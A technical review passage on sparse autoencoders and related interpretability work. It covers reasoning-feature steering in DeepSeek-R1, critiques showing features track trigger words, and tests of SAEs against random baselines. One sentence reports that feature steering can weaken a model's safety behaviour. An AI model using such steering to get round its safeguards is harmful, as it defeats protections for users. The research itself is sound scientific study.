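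The experiment shows that two specially made vectors can determine at least 724 tokens of output, but ordinary text never gives the model such vectors, so the result doesn't show how much context a comma holds in normal use. *LLM-Microscope* uses hidden states from ordinary text, but needs a specially trained decoder to turn them back into words. Neither experiment shows an unmodified model recovering a long passage from its own punctuation.

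The method would be more useful if a separate encoder network could produce the vectors directly. Mezentsev and Oseledets found some evidence that this may be possible: different solutions for the same text lie close together, and short, slightly curved paths of working solutions connect them. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried to give the first vector a more predictable meaning. Pulling it towards a standard summary vector of the text made reconstruction much worse. Requiring only that similar texts have similar vectors worked better and kept the reconstructions accurate. They left building the encoder to future work.

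## Sparse autoencoders: from reasoning features to tests against random baselines

The contextualization score measures how much text a hidden state stores, but it can't separate the concepts mixed in that state. Galichin, Korznikov and their coauthors have tried to separate them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their early papers used SAEs to find features, and in 2026 they published some of the better evidence that the usual tests of such features are too weak.

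### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state x into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, or feature, each z is that feature's activation, and b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss small:

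‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some tokens get more features than others.

Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (2.2, 1.6). One exact solution is 1 times the first direction plus 2 times the third. Another is 2.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The activations add up to 3 in the first solution and 3.8 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty. But the calculation doesn't show that the model itself combines those two directions.

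In practice, a dictionary has many more features than a hidden state has numbers. For Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers, the group has used 73,728 features. The rationale is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. At most 2,304 directions can all be exactly at right angles to one another, but two random directions in that space are typically nearly so, with a cosine of about 0.02. A model could therefore use many more than 2,304 directions with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

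### Searching for reasoning features

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, then looked for features that are active around words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". To choose the words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems, discarded words that are common in books, and picked ten. Each feature then got a ReasonScore:

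(share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' average activations. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. H is an entropy that ranges from 0, if the feature is active around only one of the words, to 1, if it is equally active around all ten. The team took the 200 highest-scoring features, read the texts that activated them, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

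They then tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the hidden states while the model runs. On the MATH-500 benchmark, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point and 8 lowered it by more than 2 points. The team tested the nine best, and one that shortened the answers, on two more benchmarks. These are three of the results, with accuracy first and the average length of the reasoning in tokens in brackets:

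| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |

Khamadeev and Galichin (2025) wrote in AIRI's summary of the work, *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, that strengthening the features made the reasoning 13–20% longer and the answers more accurate. The paper's abstract similarly reports a gain of 2.2% alongside reasoning that is 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Strengthening feature 4395 raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 points and made the reasoning about 5% longer, while strengthening feature 16778 raised accuracy by 0.8 points and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. Feature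 61104, which did best on AIME, shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains.

The gains are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest improvement is four more correct answers. The MATH-500 results are probably too high, because the team chose the features based on their scores on that same benchmark.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning creates these features. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, then continued training it on other combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. With ordinary text, they found none of the 46 features in either the base model or the reasoning model. With reasoning text, they found 4% in the base model and 51% or 60% in the reasoning model, depending on the order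 of training. They concluded that the features emerge only after fine-tuning for reasoning. The 4% is fair evidence for this, though they acknowledge that the cutoff could miss a feature that fine-tuning had only rotated.

### Reasoning or the words that go with it

A feature that only detects the word "perhaps" and its neighbours could also get a fairly high ReasonScore. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem in six models, including DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B with AIRI's SAE. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to stay inactive on typical reasoning phrases in text that contains no reasoning, and stay active on reworded reasoning.

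For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with it into web text and measured whether its activation rose. Activation rose for 45% to 90% of the features. In AIRI's SAE, it rose for 77% of features chosen on mathematics problems and 59% of those chosen on general questions, but the effect was large for only 46% and 25% respectively. All these percentages count the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens.

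They then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each of 14 combinations and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. For each feature, Gemini guessed what it detects, wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. All 248 features failed this test, including 40 from AIRI's SAE. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

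This test is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature, so a feature that tracks reasoning well but imperfectly would probably fail too. Ma and colleagues also selected features by a different statistic from ReasonScore, so they didn't test AIRI's 46 features as a group. But their objection applies more strongly to ReasonScore than to most methods, because ReasonScore starts from a list of words.

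They also suggest why SAEs might favour words. Suppose the hidden states during reasoning have two components of length 1. One lies in a direction for "wait", and the other varies with the argument and is spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. If the directions are at right angles and λ is 0.2, the penalty lowers every activation by 0.1. The activation for "wait" falls to 0.9 and the other hundred fall to zero, even though the two components were equally large.

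The steering gains don't settle whether the features represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that simple changes to a model's wording can raise scores on these benchmarks, so a direction that makes the model write "wait" more often might help without representing reasoning. In their small test, steering three features of Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. That doesn't refute AIRI's results, since the model and features were different. The lowest score is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering probably damaged the model's answers more generally.

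In their limitations section, the AIRI researchers say that the ten words may not capture all reasoning patterns, but they don't address the possibility that the features capture only the words. Ma and colleagues allow that reasoning could be spread over many features. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which suppressed the most active features in a related DeepSeek model, similarly attributes reasoning to "coordinated feature interactions rather than a standalone reasoning module". The suppression made the reasoning longer but less informative, which is another reason not to treat length as a sign of better reasoning.

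### Separating features and reusing them

SAEs often divide concepts in awkward ways. A feature for words starting with E may be active on every such word except "elephant", because the feature for "elephant" already encodes the first letter. Or an SAE may learn one feature for "red square" instead of separate features for "red" and "square". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first and found that many features broke down into simpler ones.

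In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing features that point in similar directions. At each training step, they divide the dictionary into random blocks of 8,192 features and find each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature in its block. They square these values, average them, and add the result to the loss with a weight of 0.25. On Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition, the "red square" problem, by 15% compared with BatchTopK. In the abstract, they also claim 9% more distinct features, but in the body of the paper, 9% is the share of OrtSAE's features that had no close counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary, compared with 1.5% the other way round.

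Matryoshka, an existing design that learns broad and narrow features at separate levels, had less absorption than OrtSAE. At layer 20 its rate was 0.015, compared with 0.095 for OrtSAE and 0.220 for BatchTopK. OrtSAE reconstructed the hidden states more accurately than Matryoshka and needed less computation. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) similarly penalizes overlaps between all pairs of features, to make it easier to change one without affecting others.

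*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), the group's other 2026 paper on features, seems to conflict with the claim that fine-tuning creates reasoning features. The team trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by only about 7–8%, and SAEs trained directly on the chat models were about 9% better. On 13% to 17% of tokens, the two versions had clearly different hidden states, yet the base model's SAE still captured part of the difference by activating other features. The team concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. The group also found that steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

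The two papers use different tests, so both results can hold. The reasoning paper looks for one matching direction, whereas *Feature Drift* mainly tests whether the old dictionary can rebuild the new hidden states. Good reconstruction can't rule out new features. In the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild anything along (0.6, 0.8), even if (0.6, 0.8) is a new concept.

### Testing SAEs where the answer is known

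In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues examined whether reconstruction and other standard tests can show that an SAE has found the right features. They first made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each state. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The team then made some features up to 20,000 times as frequent as others, which is closer to real data. TopK recovered 43%, and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so that score did not reflect the difference in recovery.

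The percentages make the failure look somewhat worse than it is because they count rare and common features equally. With the frequencies the team used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If TopK found mainly the common features, as the paper reports, it recovered nearly everything in a typical hidden state. A researcher looking for a rare feature would still probably miss it.

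The artificial data are also unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the group's main tests on Gemma-2-2B. But real features are correlated, which makes them harder to separate. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

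### Testing SAEs against random baselines

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder. In the third, the soft-frozen baseline, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

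The researchers used three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each feature and then predicted which texts would activate it. For probing, a simple classifier used the single best feature to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment. For editing, they changed feature activations to make the model's output, for example, place Paris in Japan but keep French as the language spoken there.

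According to the abstract, the baselines nearly match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 for probing comes from a baseline with a frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The 0.72 for editing comes from the soft-frozen baseline, which scored 0.66 on probing.

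The soft-frozen baseline is also far from random. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction consists of 0.8 times that starting direction plus a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with a real feature can therefore reach about 0.6, compared with a typical 0.02 by chance. The paper correctly calculates that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests.

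The paper's own results suggest that the learned component matters. These are the scores for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B:

| Decoder directions | Longest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at random | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Within cosine 0.95 of start | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Within cosine 0.90 of start | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
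| Within cosine 0.80 of start | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fully trained | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Random directions score barely higher. Allowing a learned component of just 0.31 closes most of the remaining gap. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, the test hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one, since the trained SAE scored 0.527 and a baseline that explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing scored 0.485.

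Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, so freezing the decoder leaves the part most relevant to these tests free to learn. Fixing the encoder's directions is a harder check, and it lowered the scores more. Only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and probing fell to 0.64. Chance is 0.5 on both tests, so these scores are still worryingly high for features with random encoder directions. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by accident.

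"Match" overstates the overall result. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons can't show that trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well. These objections don't undermine the paper's main conclusion that high scores on the standard tests don't prove an SAE has found the model's real features. This doesn't mean SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

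### Consequences for the group's earlier papers

Galichin and colleagues described their reasoning SAE as reliable because it explained 84.2% of the variance. Given the results of *Sanity Checks*, that figure is weak evidence that its features are real. A better test would calculate ReasonScores for a partly frozen SAE, examine its top 200 features in the same way, and steer with the best ones. If that also produced dozens of plausible reasoning features and similar gains, the original 46 features would lose most of their significance.

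The claim that OrtSAE performs as well as other designs rests partly on the interpretability, probing and editing tests that the baselines nearly passed. Its lower composition is also weak evidence, because random directions have no simpler parts in common and should do well on that measure too. The reduction in absorption is more convincing, but *Sanity Checks* didn't run the absorption test on its baselines. *Feature Drift* depends heavily on reconstruction, which a soft-frozen dictionary can do almost as well as a trained one.

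Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data, and running every test used to support the SAE on the baselines too. Another approach is to check whether separate SAEs learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that some features appeared in both of two SAEs while others had no counterpart. Two independent sets of random directions would have almost no matches, so training must have produced the common features. The unmatched features were often interpretable too, which fits the finding that interpretability is a weak test.

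*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, extends this check to SAEs of different sizes. If a model has a fixed set of basic features, larger SAEs should recover a growing set of stable ones. This happened in two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. The result is some of the better evidence that SAEs learn something real, though stable features could still be detectors for common words.
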